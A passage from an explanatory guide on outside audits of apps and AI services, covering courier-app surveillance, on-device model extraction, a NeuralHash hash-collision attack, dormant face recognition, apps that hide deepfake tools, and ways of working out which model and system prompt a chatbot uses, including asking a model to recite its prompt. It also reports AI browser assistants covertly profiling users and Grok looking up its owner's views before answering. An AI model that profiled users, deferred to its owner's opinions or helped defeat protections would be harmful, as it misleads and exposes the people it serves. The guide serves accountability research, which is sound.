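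The inspections produced the findings with the clearest effect on couriers' work. The app's traffic included the excellence score but not the formula, which the company held. Glovo calculated the score from a courier's last 28 days of activity, giving more weight to recent days. In Florence, orders delivered counted for 45 per cent, customer feedback for 33 per cent, work during busy periods for 17 per cent, and missing a booked shift for 5 per cent. The system then rescaled the results against those of every other courier in the city.

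Couriers with higher scores could book shifts first when the calendar opened at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays. Foodinho maintained that couriers chose their hours freely. The authority checked the company's booking data and found that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so a low score could mean less work. It treated this priority system as automated decision-making that significantly affected couriers. European law requires safeguards for such decisions, including a way to contest them and have a person review them. The authority found that Foodinho had not provided these safeguards.

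It reached a similar conclusion about closed accounts. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and temporarily blocked accounts 53,861 times. Blocks were automatic when, for example, a courier's documents had expired. The company submitted an expert report to show that people were involved in these decisions, but the report was based on far fewer deactivations than the inspectors had counted.

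The authority fined Foodinho €5 million, banned it from using face recognition on couriers, and ordered it to switch off location tracking when the app is in the background. According to the decision, 36,545 active couriers were affected; Smalley's *DeliveryHero subsidiary fined $5.2 million for tracking drivers' geolocation* reports more than 35,000. The authority also ordered Foodinho to analyse exactly what personal data it exchanges with third parties through the third parties' code. Outsiders had been doing roughly the same analysis since 2021.

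Foodinho said it had been unaware of the fixed rating and of some data transfers, which the authority took as evidence of serious negligence. The authority also counted against the company an earlier order from 2021, which had come with a €2.6 million fine. Foodinho had disputed the authority's jurisdiction because the platform belonged to its Spanish parent. After the decision, however, the company agreed to pay a reduced fine and not to contest the corrective measures, and it received 90 extra days to carry them out, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

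Reversing.Works takes credit for uncovering two of the main findings, the off-shift tracking and the undisclosed recipients. That seems fair, and it is an unusually good result for a small team. Of the six claims that lead from code to a harmed person, the investigators had got as far as the fourth, that data leaves the device. The authority's inspections supported later claims about the excellence score, but not about the off-shift locations. The authority found that Foodinho was able to use those locations, but did not find that it had used them against anyone. Neither the traffic nor the inspections explained why the couriers in Turin had lost their accounts.

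### AI browser assistants

Most AI assistants have to send the user's prompt to a server because the model runs there, so sending it is not a sign of wrongdoing. It is at least suspicious, however, when a courier app sends a courier's location at two in the morning. For AI products, the useful evidence is what other data the app sends with the prompt and whether anyone besides the operator receives it.

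Vekaria and colleagues studied ten browser assistants in *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025). These extensions add a chatbot to a web browser and can read the page the user is viewing. The team decrypted the traffic while browsing as an invented user, a wealthy millennial man in California. They visited both public pages and private ones, such as a university health portal.

Several assistants sent the full contents of the page the user was viewing to their own servers, in some cases without the user asking them anything. One, Merlin, also collected what the user typed into forms. Sider and TinaMind sent users' prompts and identifying information to Google Analytics. Sending the page can be legitimate, since an assistant needs it to write a summary, but sending users' prompts to an advertising company's analytics service is much harder to justify.

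The team could not tell from the traffic whether an operator was building a profile of the user, so it questioned the assistants. It first revealed details about the persona in its prompts, using in turn the three features that all ten assistants shared: search, chatting about a web page and summarising one. It then asked five test questions about the persona, and afterwards combined them into a single "profiling prompt". Another prompt tested whether the assistant tailored its answers to the user. The team used the profiling prompt and the tailoring prompt both within the same context and outside it, to find out whether the assistant had carried the information over.

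A language model can guess a user's age or interests without having a profile, so the team also ran a control condition in which the assistant had received none of the earlier prompts and each question was asked in a new tab. If an assistant correctly states the persona's income outside the original context, but not in the control, it must have stored the information somewhere.

*Big Help or Big Brother?* reports that several assistants inferred characteristics such as age, gender, income and interests, and used them to personalise answers in other browsing contexts. Perplexity was the only assistant that showed no sign of profiling or personalisation. This negative result is less informative than the positive ones, because an assistant could also pass the test if its operator stored a detailed profile but didn't give it to the model that answers questions.

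Intercepted traffic also doesn't show where data goes after it reaches the operator's server. Many AI products are built on another company's model, and the server may forward the prompt to that company, or to anyone else, without the browser contacting them.

### DeepSeek and ByteDance

A chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025, and security companies soon reverse engineered it. NowSecure, an American app-testing company, reported in February that the iPhone version sent some registration and device data without encryption. It also found that the app sent data to servers belonging to Volcengine, the cloud computing business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

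Many companies rent servers from cloud providers, which don't necessarily read what their customers store, so the connection to Volcengine did not show that ByteDance was receiving users' conversations for its own purposes. That month, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had also confirmed that DeepSeek was communicating with ByteDance, but it did not yet know what data was involved, or how much.

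The commission questioned DeepSeek directly and announced in April 2025 that the company had sent users' prompts, along with device and network information, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology without users' consent. The recipient is the ByteDance affiliate behind Volcengine. DeepSeek told the commission that it used the affiliate's services to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending prompts on 10 April. As in Italy, outsiders had identified the recipient, and a regulator with legal powers established more about what data the recipient got and why.

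### What a clean result means

Traffic analysis sometimes finds little to report. In *TikTok vs Douyin* (2021), Citizen Lab compared TikTok with Douyin, ByteDance's version of the app for China, and did not observe either app collecting contacts, photos, recordings or precise locations without the user's permission. The two apps share much of their code, and settings sent from the server help determine which features run. Citizen Lab also found apparently dormant code in TikTok that seemed to be meant for Douyin.

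This is useful evidence about how the tested versions behaved on the test phones, but the server could send different settings the next day, or only to users in one country. The Associated Press reported a possible case of regional variation in February 2025. Feroot Security, a Canadian company, had found heavily obfuscated code on DeepSeek's web login page with links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Independent experts confirmed its presence. Neither Feroot nor the experts saw data go to China Mobile when they logged in from North America, but they could not rule out that it did for other users.

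A test can also show no problems because the investigator failed to decrypt the relevant messages, as nearly happened with mParticle. Some apps encrypt a message's contents a second time, so they remain unreadable after a proxy removes the outer layer of encryption. The investigator may still be able to use Frida to capture the contents before the app encrypts them. Data that one company's server sends to another's never passes through the phone, so testing the phone cannot reveal it.

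Investigators can intercept more traffic than they can interpret. The Norwegian security company mnemonic (2020) recorded traffic from a group of mobile apps in its testing lab between May and December 2019. It found data sharing that it considered highly problematic, but wrote that the volume of traffic and its lack of inside knowledge made it hard to get a complete picture.

These audits are getting harder in some respects because developers are obfuscating more of their code. Langton and Ng's warning about clean test phones also applies to the Glovo tests, which used a real courier's account but a new device. Reversing.Works says that such research is expensive and that it is trying to make the work easier for unions and other groups.

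Companies have an interest in treating a study that finds no wrongdoing as proof that there was none. When TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, testified before the US Congress in March 2023, he cited Citizen Lab's study in the company's defence. Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, objected that the researchers had explicitly said they could not see what happened to users' data once it reached TikTok's servers.

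## Models and dormant features found on the device

Running an AI model on the user's device saves the cost of a server and keeps photos off the network. On-device models are also the easiest kind for an outsider to test. An investigator can copy the model and run it on any number of test images, without an account that the company could close. The company can't see the tests or change the model during them. The copy also gives the investigator white-box access.

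A copy of a model does not show how the app uses it. The app may never run the model, as happened with the face recognition system in Meta's smart glasses app, or it may run the model and ignore the output.

### From a model file to an error rate

Model files are usually large and often have extensions, such as .tflite or .pte, that identify the software that runs them. An investigator can search the app's package for these files, but some apps download their models only after installation, so the investigator may also need to run the app and search the phone's storage. The file's name and the model's layers and output shape may indicate what kind of model it is. If the developer reused a public model, as is common, the investigator can read its original documentation.

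Reconstructing the input format is usually harder. Apps usually crop a photo, resize it and rescale its colour values before giving it to a model. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes the format for NeuralHash, a model that Apple built to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. Its input is 360 by 360 pixels, with colour values between −1 and 1, whereas image files normally store those values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A model that receives the wrong range will usually still produce an answer, but a bad one, so an investigator could mistake their own error for a flaw in the model. The decompiled code around the model often shows the right steps. Investigators can also run the same picture through the app and their copy of the model, and check that the results agree.

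Investigators also need labels to interpret a model's output, which would otherwise be a long list of decimals. *Impressively Scary* (2025), an interview study, showed 21 people what the models inside Instagram and TikTok infer from a picture. The study reports that Instagram's model scores more than 500 concepts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for concepts it detects in the image. TikTok's model outputs a specific age and a number called "boy_prob", which is close to 1 when the model predicts that the person is male.

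To measure errors, the investigator needs a set of test images with known answers. For a model that compares faces, there are two error rates:

- The **false non-match rate** is the share of same-person pairs that the system treats as different people.
- The **false match rate** is the share of different-person pairs that the system treats as the same person.

A face recognition model measures how different two faces are, and the app accepts them as the same person if the difference is below some threshold. A stricter threshold causes more false non-matches and fewer false matches. The investigator therefore needs the app's threshold as well as its model, or the error rates they measure may not apply to the app.

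### Compiled and encrypted models

Developers can make a model harder to copy by compiling it into machine code for a particular type of processor. This leaves no separate model file that standard tools can open. Each operator, or basic mathematical step, becomes a function in a program, and the compiler may merge several operators to save time.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reverses this. The tool uses Ghidra, a free decompiler, to extract the functions and the dimensions of the data they handle. It works out which operator each function performs, partly from those dimensions and partly by having a language model read the decompiled code, and then recovers the operator's settings. Finally, it runs the program and monitors its memory to find the weights and the connections between operators. Any input in the right format works, because the data passes through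 the whole network whatever its content.

The team tested the tool on 96 compiled programs made from 12 common models. It recovered 88 of them almost exactly. The other eight were quantized, meaning their weights had been rounded to save memory. The recovered versions of these were only similar to the originals, and their first answer was right 72 per cent of the time on average. A copy that inaccurate would be a poor basis for studying bias, where the difference between two groups may be a few percentage points. Commercial apps may also add protections that these test programs did not have.

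Investigators who only want error rates can often avoid decompiling the model. Decompiling with NeuroDeX requires running the compiled program, and anyone who can run it can give it test images and record the outputs. The weights matter more for attacks like the one on NeuralHash, which calculate how changing each pixel would alter the output.

Encrypting a model gives limited protection for a similar reason. The device has to decrypt the model before running it, so the key usually passes through a machine the investigator controls. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) found this weakness in Examplify, a program for taking exams at home. Examplify kept some of its code libraries encrypted on the student's computer. Their analysis tool extracted the key from the program, along with a few false candidates, and a simple script decrypted the libraries in under a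 minute. Secure hardware that hides its memory from the computer's owner could prevent this, but Burgess and colleagues noted that Intel was dropping its version from consumer chips.

### Measuring bias in exam software and social media

Examplify was the most widely used exam software at American law schools, with 99 of the top 180 using it. It compares a student's face with an existing photo before the exam, and can repeat the check during the exam if the school chooses. A student who fails the first check can't start the exam, and if a student fails a later one, the software flags the exam for a person to review.

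Burgess and colleagues found the name of a public face recognition package, face-api.js, inside Examplify. They established that Examplify used the pre-trained models available on the package's GitHub page, so they did not need to extract the model's weights. They then ran those models on four face datasets that researchers use for testing.

| Collection | False non-matches, all | Black | White | Asian | False matches, all |
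|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.66% | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 21% |
| Multi-PIE | 9.2% | not measured | not measured | not measured | 19% |
| LFWA+ | 22% | 23% | 22% | 18% | 0.69% |
| VGGFace2 | 14% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 0.42% |

The team reports an average false non-match rate of 11.47 per cent, the mean of the rates for the four collections, which range from under 1 per cent to 22 per cent. At the average rate, an exam hall would turn away about one genuine student in nine, which would be unacceptable. The collection with the fewest false non-matches also had the most false matches. On MORPH-II, the model would have accepted about one impostor in five.

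The evidence of racial bias is mixed. Burgess and colleagues report that the model put some minority groups at a disadvantage in both LFWA+ and VGGFace2. On VGGFace2, it produced false non-matches in 20 per cent of comparisons of Black people and 13 per cent of comparisons of white people. The gap was only one percentage point on LFWA+, and white people fared slightly worse on MORPH-II. The model may well treat Black students unfairly under some conditions, but these figures don't measure the size of the effect in real exams, where lighting, cameras and the age of the reference photo all vary.

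The findings also can't show how many students Examplify turned away. The team did not examine the companies' servers, for legal and ethical reasons, and did not collect data on individual students. Human reviewers may have corrected many of the later flags, although Burgess and colleagues worried that a flag would make a reviewer presume the student guilty. They recommended that schools avoid face recognition and have people check students' identities.

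West and colleagues (2024) had to get past obfuscated code to study the models in Instagram and TikTok. They worked out how each app prepared its images, then ran the models on faces from different demographic groups. TikTok's estimates of age and gender were less accurate for minors and for Black people. Instagram's scores for some concepts varied with the demographic group of the person in the picture, even though the concepts were unrelated to demographics.

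As with Examplify, these errors in a model's output don't by themselves show harm to users. A wrong age estimate could matter a great deal if TikTok used it to decide what a child may see, but very little if it only adjusted a camera effect. The model file doesn't show how TikTok uses the estimate, so an investigator would have to trace it through the app's code and, if it leaves the phone, through the network traffic.

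### NeuralHash and the version problem

Apple announced in 2021 that it would check photos on users' devices before they were uploaded to iCloud. An algorithm called NeuralHash would compute a hash of each photo, and the system would compare that hash with a database of hashes of known abuse images. Unlike the MD5 hashes in the border app BXAQ, these hashes are perceptual, so similar-looking pictures get similar hashes and a cropped or resized copy would still match.

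Struppek and colleagues extracted the model from a Mac. Its neural network turns a picture into 128 numbers. The system multiplies these by a stored matrix to get 96 new numbers, then turns each into one bit of the hash according to whether it is positive or negative.

The team then tried to alter harmless pictures so that their hashes matched those of other pictures. In place of the abuse database, it used the hashes of 20,580 photos of dogs. For each test picture, the attack picked the dog hash that was already closest, and then adjusted the pixels in small steps to reduce this quantity:

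L = (1/96) × Σ max(0, −yᵢsᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the number whose sign sets the i-th bit of the altered picture's hash, and sᵢ is +1 if the target bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. A bit that already matches adds nothing to the sum, while a wrong bit adds more the further yᵢ is from zero. Because the team had the weights, it could calculate which pixel changes would reduce L fastest. A second term penalised visible changes to the picture.

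The attack succeeded on 90.81 per cent of 10,000 pictures, after about 1,190 steps on average. Many of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, though these were often hard to notice. Someone with only a few target hashes would probably succeed less often, since the target for each picture in the test was the closest of more than 20,000 hashes.

Struppek and colleagues warned that people could use the method to frame innocent users, but their experiment did not show this. Apple put the real database on devices only in encrypted form, so an attacker would first need to get the hashes of some abuse images in it. The altered pictures might also have to get past human reviewers.

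After outsiders tested the extracted model, Apple said it was not the final version. Apple dropped the plan without releasing the final version, so outsiders could not check whether it was any better. The 90.81 per cent figure therefore applies only to the version on the Mac. Any particular pair of pictures with matching hashes is also specific to that version, because a retrained model would produce different hashes.

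The general weakness would probably have remained after an update, however. The attack needs the model's weights, which any system that computes these hashes on the user's device has to store there, and it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Apple's training. Apple's reply was a good objection to the exact numbers but a weaker one to the criticism of the design.

Any company whose model has been extracted can raise the same objection. Investigators can prepare for it by recording the app's version, the date and a hash of the model file, and by repeating the test on later versions. They can also say which of their conclusions would change if the company retrained the model.

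### Face recognition in Meta's smart glasses app

In June 2026 outsiders found a complete face recognition system on the phones of people who use Meta's smart glasses. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, examined version 273.0.0.21 of the glasses' Android app, using an ordinary account. Buchodi, a security researcher, found three models:

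- **SCRFD** (3.4 megabytes) finds faces in an image.
- **KPSAligner** (117 kilobytes) crops each face and lines it up.
- **SFace** (96 megabytes) turns the face into a fingerprint of 2,048 numbers.

The phone downloads these models separately through Meta's own delivery system, so an investigator who searched only the app's package could have missed them. SCRFD and SFace are the names of published research models, so it was easy to tell what the files were for. But Meta's SFace is more than twice the size of the public version, which produces at most 512 numbers per face. Testing the public model, as Burgess and colleagues did for Examplify, would therefore not give reliable error rates for Meta's.

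These models alone don't prove that an app is meant to recognise people, since, as Buchodi points out, many apps detect faces to frame or focus a picture. An empty database on the phone is better evidence. One table has a column for a person's name, which an app that only focused a camera wouldn't need. Another table is for faces, each linked to a person. A search index is designed to store one fingerprint of exactly 2,048 numbers per face, which matches the length of SFace's output.

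To compare two fingerprints, a and b, the index uses their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one fingerprint by the corresponding number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for the fingerprints' lengths. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the faces are by the model's measure. Buchodi found that a fingerprint produced by the app had a length of 0.999999, so the app evidently scales every fingerprint to a length of 1, which is standard for face recognition.

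Buchodi then ran the system by calling the app's existing recognition routine on a 1970 portrait photo of the philosopher Michel Foucault. In the first run, the index was empty, so there was nobody to match. The app saved the cropped face and its fingerprint in a folder called NameTagsPending and showed no notification. Before the second run, Buchodi added one fingerprint to the index. This time the phone displayed a "Person recognized" notification with the text "Recognized Michel Foucault", and the app saved nothing in the folder.

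The two runs show that the parts work together, but they don't measure how well the system tells people apart. Measuring that would take thousands of faces, as in the Examplify study.

The first run is more worrying for privacy because the app kept a record of a face it did not recognise. The files were unencrypted and stayed on the phone after a restart, although other apps could not normally open the folder. Buchodi took the folder's name to mean that the faces were still to be named, and noted that such files could be used to identify people later. This reading is natural, but it relies on a developer's choice of name, and such names misled Cure53 more than once in the Chinese police app. Buchodi also didn't observe anything adding names to the saved faces.

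Buchodi published a clear account of where the evidence stopped:

| What Buchodi could demonstrate | What Buchodi could not demonstrate |
|---|---|
| The three models are on the phone | The system is active for ordinary users |
| The app can detect a face, compute its fingerprint and search the index | Meta sends names or faces to the database |
| A match produces a notification with the person's name | A user can open the notification, because the screen it leads to is missing |
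| The app saves unrecognised faces when someone forces the system to run | The feature's menus appear on an ordinary account |

Of the six claims that connect code to a harmed person, Buchodi proved the first two, that the code was present and that it worked when called. The third, that it runs for ordinary users, remained unproven. Human Rights Watch had made a mistake on this third claim with Face++ when it treated code present in an app as code in use.

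WIRED published its own investigation at about the same time, which Horne (2026) summarises in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. WIRED reviewed the app's code and found the same three kinds of model, along with references to a feature called NameTag. It reported that Meta had added core parts of the system as early as January. A version from May appeared to rename the feature "Connections", with text inviting users to "remember the people you met". The app had more than 50 million downloads.

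Comparing the versions showed that Meta was still developing the feature, since abandoned code doesn't usually get a new name and new text for users. Internal Meta documents that *The New York Times* had reported on in February also described plans for face recognition in the glasses.

Meta's spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, told WIRED that the findings were "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features, and that "nothing has shipped to consumers and no final decision has been made". The second statement is misleading because Meta had put the models on customers' phones, although no customer seems to have been able to use the feature, which fits what Buchodi found. Meta also said it was not building a central face database. The app's design is consistent with that, since it searches for matches on the phone. But the app's database belongs to a system for synchronising data between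 devices, and an outsider can't see what Meta would have sent through it.

By 8 June, four days after Buchodi's article, Meta had removed the face recognition code from the app, according to *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), published by EFF, and *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026), published by the technology site Engadget. No regulator had ordered the removal, and nobody had shown that the feature had harmed anyone. Outsiders can object to a dormant feature before it affects people, so they may get results with much less proof than the Glovo investigators needed. But Meta could put the code back in a later update, and an investigator would have to examine each new version to find out.

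### Feature flags

Companies often ship a feature before they want people to use it, and control it with a feature flag. When the app starts, it typically sends the company's server details such as the account, the country and the app's version. The server replies with a list of settings, and the app runs the feature only if the relevant setting is on. Developers use flags to release a feature to a few users first, compare two designs, or turn off something that has gone wrong.

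Two people with identical copies of an app can therefore have different features. Investigators can often find a flag in decompiled code and turn it on for their own phone, for example by using Frida to change the result of the check or a proxy to alter the server's reply. Either method shows what the feature does, as Buchodi's direct call to the recognition routine did, but not that the company has turned it on for anyone else.

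To find out whether a dormant feature has been turned on, the investigator needs the settings that real users receive. A recording of the server's reply to one ordinary account is good evidence about that account on that day. Estimating how many people have a feature, or determining whether a company is targeting one country, requires volunteers with different accounts and phones. Even then, the feature may depend on a further condition that none of the volunteers meets.

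### Apps that hide sexual deepfake tools

Some app makers exploit this flexibility to deceive the app stores. In November 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics and WIRED exposed a network of apps that posed as ordinary AI tools but could generate sexual deepfakes from photos of real people. AI Forensics published its findings in *Advertised by Design*, a report by Paul Bouchaud. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) describes its method in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*.

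The researchers started with one app on Google Play that offered to change people's hairstyles and clothes. They analysed its code and the interfaces it used to communicate with its server. People who installed the app from its normal store page saw ordinary editing tools. People who arrived through certain advertisements on Meta's platforms could instead get a web page, loaded inside the app, with tools for making sexual images.

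*More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) adds detail from WIRED's investigation about how the mechanism worked. After installation, an app sent a remote server the user's language, a unique identifier and the source that had referred the user. The server then decided which version of the app to show. One such app, Viefur, advertised AI portraits of pets. The researchers linked the hidden version to Facebook and Instagram advertisements for deepfakes, but did not establish every condition that triggered it.

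Static analysis alone would not have reliably identified these apps. It can show that an app loads a web page from an address the server chooses, but many harmless apps do that too. A single test on a clean phone could also have missed the deepfake tools, because a researcher who installs the app from its store page looks like an ordinary visitor or a store's reviewer. To find the hidden version, an investigator has to reach the app the same way its intended customers do. Changing one detail at a time, such as the referral source or language, can then reveal which details the server uses to choose a version.

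AI Forensics next used configuration data from the websites behind the apps to find other apps in the network. According to 林, this produced records of 444 apps, though not all of them were in the stores at once. On 11 September 2026, 27 were still available on Google Play and 21 on Apple's App Store. The researchers also searched Meta's public ad library for the network's characteristic wording and other features, and found more than 84,000 matching advertisements since January.

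The shared configuration is good evidence that the apps are connected, but it doesn't show that the researchers opened a deepfake tool in all 444 of them. The advertisement count depends on how well the search pattern separated this network's advertisements from those of other networks. Patel reports that the 27 apps on Google Play had more than 350,000 downloads in total. Some of those users may never have seen the hidden tools, so the total doesn't show how many people made deepfakes, let alone how many victims there were.

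Bouchaud concluded that a single commercial operator ran hundreds of disposable apps and domains. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the investigation traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited.

Apple removed 19 apps after receiving details of the investigation. Its spokesperson, Adam Dema, said that the apps had complied with the rules at review and that their developers had later replaced the content of the website each app loaded. In the researchers' account, however, the server showed different content to different people at the same time. Both accounts could be true. Apple could catch content replaced for everyone by opening the apps again after approval, but a second review from the same starting point would again miss content that the server showed only to other people.

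Google had already removed most of the apps by the time WIRED contacted it, and did not comment. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. Similar apps and advertisements were still appearing as WIRED finished its investigation.

Apple had tightened the wording of its rules two weeks earlier. Heer (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, quotes the new wording, which bans "any hidden, dormant, or undocumented features", and points out that the rule itself was not new. Read literally, the guideline would also forbid the unreleased features that large companies routinely ship behind flags. Apple would have to distinguish features that aren't ready from features the developer is concealing, and the code for the two can look much the same.

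Other developers used the same trick despite the tighter wording. In *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, Saleh (2026) found 19 iPhone apps, released within 12 days, that Apple had approved as harmless tools. A remote switch then made them imitate Meta's advertising manager and steal users' Facebook sessions. Saleh had reported the scheme to Apple in July 2025, with samples of the apps and recordings of their traffic. *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) relays a report that Apple removed the 19 apps the day after Saleh published. Publication got a faster response than the private report, as it had with Meta's glasses.

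An app can be dangerous without a hidden mode. 林 also describes a study by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), who tested 155 face-swapping apps simply by using them with four sets of images. In 109 of the apps, about 70 per cent, every set produced a nude image with a swapped face.

People who already have an app may still be able to use it after a store removes it. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (October 2026) reported that test accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy could download dozens of apps for making sexual images of people. Some of the apps kept working on the test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores. An investigator with a copy of a removed app can therefore sometimes keep testing it, for as long as its operator leaves the server running.

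## Finding out which model and instructions a service uses

Most chatbots and coding agents run their models on the operator's servers, so there is no model file on the user's device to copy and test. Outsiders may not know which model a service uses. This matters for accountability because safety tests and published scores describe particular models. The results may not apply to a service that uses a different model or gives the model instructions that change its behaviour.

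Investigators can look for traces of the model in the client and in the service's replies. They can also collect many replies and compare them statistically with replies from a known copy of the model.

### Traces in the client and the replies

A hosted model can leave several kinds of trace:

- Replies from the server often carry fields that the app doesn't display, including one with the model's name. A browser's developer tools or an intercepting proxy will show them.
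- Configuration files in the client may list the models the service can use and the settings for each.
- The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, may be in the client's code or in the messages it sends. Users can also ask the model to recite it.
- Tool calls are requests from the model to other software, such as a search engine. Some services show users the search terms.
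- Visible reasoning is text that the model produces before its answer.

An operator can change the model name that appears in a service's replies, so the name is more convincing evidence when the operator had no reason to put it there. In March 2026, just after the AI code editor company Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2, a developer called Fynn found such a name in Cursor's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its service. According to cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, the model's identifier contained its origin, training method, version and serving configuration. Fynn commented that Cursor should "at least rename the model ID".

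The identifier pointed to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then found that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), was identical to Kimi's. Du concluded that Composer 2 was almost certainly a further-trained version of Moonshot's model. The tokenizer match would have been weak evidence by itself, because a company can reuse a tokenizer without the model it came with, but together with the identifier it left little doubt.

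Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to produce the final model. Outsiders could not have worked that out from the traces. Du had also asked publicly why Cursor wasn't respecting Kimi's licence or paying fees. Outsiders couldn't use the traces to check this either, because an agreement between two companies would not appear in a model's replies. Cursor later published its training method. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the company took Kimi's openly available weights, trained them further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks.

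In September 2025, ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI was switching them to models they had not chosen. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September and attributes it to telemetry, the data that software reports about its own operation. The telemetry included the name of an undocumented model, gpt-5-chat-safety.

The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could move individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or GPT-5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI had announced this kind of routing earlier in the month, but for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category. Users could not turn the switching off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

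Turley's statement confirmed the switching but did not mention gpt-5-chat-safety. The name suggests a model meant for delicate conversations, but it doesn't show how that model differed from GPT-5 or what triggered the switch.

Turley also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Models are generally unreliable at identifying themselves. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models which model they were. The models could name their family and developer, but they were right less than 5 per cent of the time about details such as their size. A system prompt telling them that they were Meta's Llama made them much less accurate about their family too. ChatGPT may do better if OpenAI supplies the right name in its instructions, but then the user has to trust OpenAI to do so.

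### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's views

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows users some of its reasoning and searches. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it was looking up Musk's opinions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports reproducing this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X with the query "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

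The searches are better evidence than the reasoning displayed with them, because a query and its results record something the software did, while a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer.

Grok did not always search for Musk's views. For another user, it looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison with a table. The Decoder's *xai says grok 4 is no longer searching for musks views* (2025) reports that Grok also looked up Musk's posts when users asked about abortion and US immigration. These examples show that Grok 4 sometimes consulted Musk's views on controversial questions. They don't show whether Grok would have answered differently without the posts, or how often it consulted them, which would take many repeated runs to measure.

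xAI confirmed the behaviour on 15 July. It said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was xAI's product, and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the system prompt and published the changes. As Willison (2025) noted, a new line told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

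### Why a recited system prompt is weak evidence

A secret instruction to follow Musk would have been a simpler and, for xAI, more damaging explanation for the searches. Willison checked for one by asking Grok to show its system prompt and search tool instructions. Neither mentioned Musk, and Willison guessed that the behaviour was an unintended result of Grok having information about who owned xAI. Four days later, the company gave much the same explanation.

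Willison's guess was probably right, but the recited prompt was weak support for it. A language model recites its prompt the same way it generates any other answer, so it can omit lines, paraphrase them or invent plausible ones. The operator can also instruct it to withhold parts. Willison argued that xAI did not seem to be hiding anything, because the prompt allowed Grok to discuss its guidelines if a user explicitly asked. His argument is partly circular, because the line giving that permission came from the same recital.

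Instructions that a model recites are more credible if investigators can get the same text in new conversations, from different accounts and with differently worded requests. Invented instructions tend to vary between attempts, so a long passage that repeats word for word is probably real. It may still be incomplete, or it may be an old prompt that leaked onto the web and ended up in the model's training data.

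Finding the prompt in the client gives much stronger evidence than asking the model for its instructions, which it may not repeat accurately. If a coding agent assembles its instructions on the user's computer, decompiled code or intercepted traffic can show the exact text it sends, though the server may add more.

A developer can also publish its prompts, as xAI did, which gives investigators a text to compare with what the model recites. But the published version may not be the one in use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

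### Testing a service against a reference copy

Statistical tests can be used even when the operator hides the model's name and prompt. A language model usually picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so even two identical copies will give different answers to the same prompt. Over many answers, though, both copies should produce the same wordings at similar rates. An auditor can therefore collect answers from a service and from a trusted reference copy, then test whether both samples come from the same distribution.

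Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. The team took 25 random 100-character passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about 10 continuations per prompt from the service and the same number from the reference copy, using the same settings. The team limited each continuation to 50 tokens.
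3. Compare continuations of the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token. If every word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match at three positions.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the service's sample, and pairs with one continuation from each. Combine the averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
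5. Work out how large the distance could be by chance. One way is to mix the two samples, split them at random into two new groups and calculate the distance again, many times over. The p-value is the share of these random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one.
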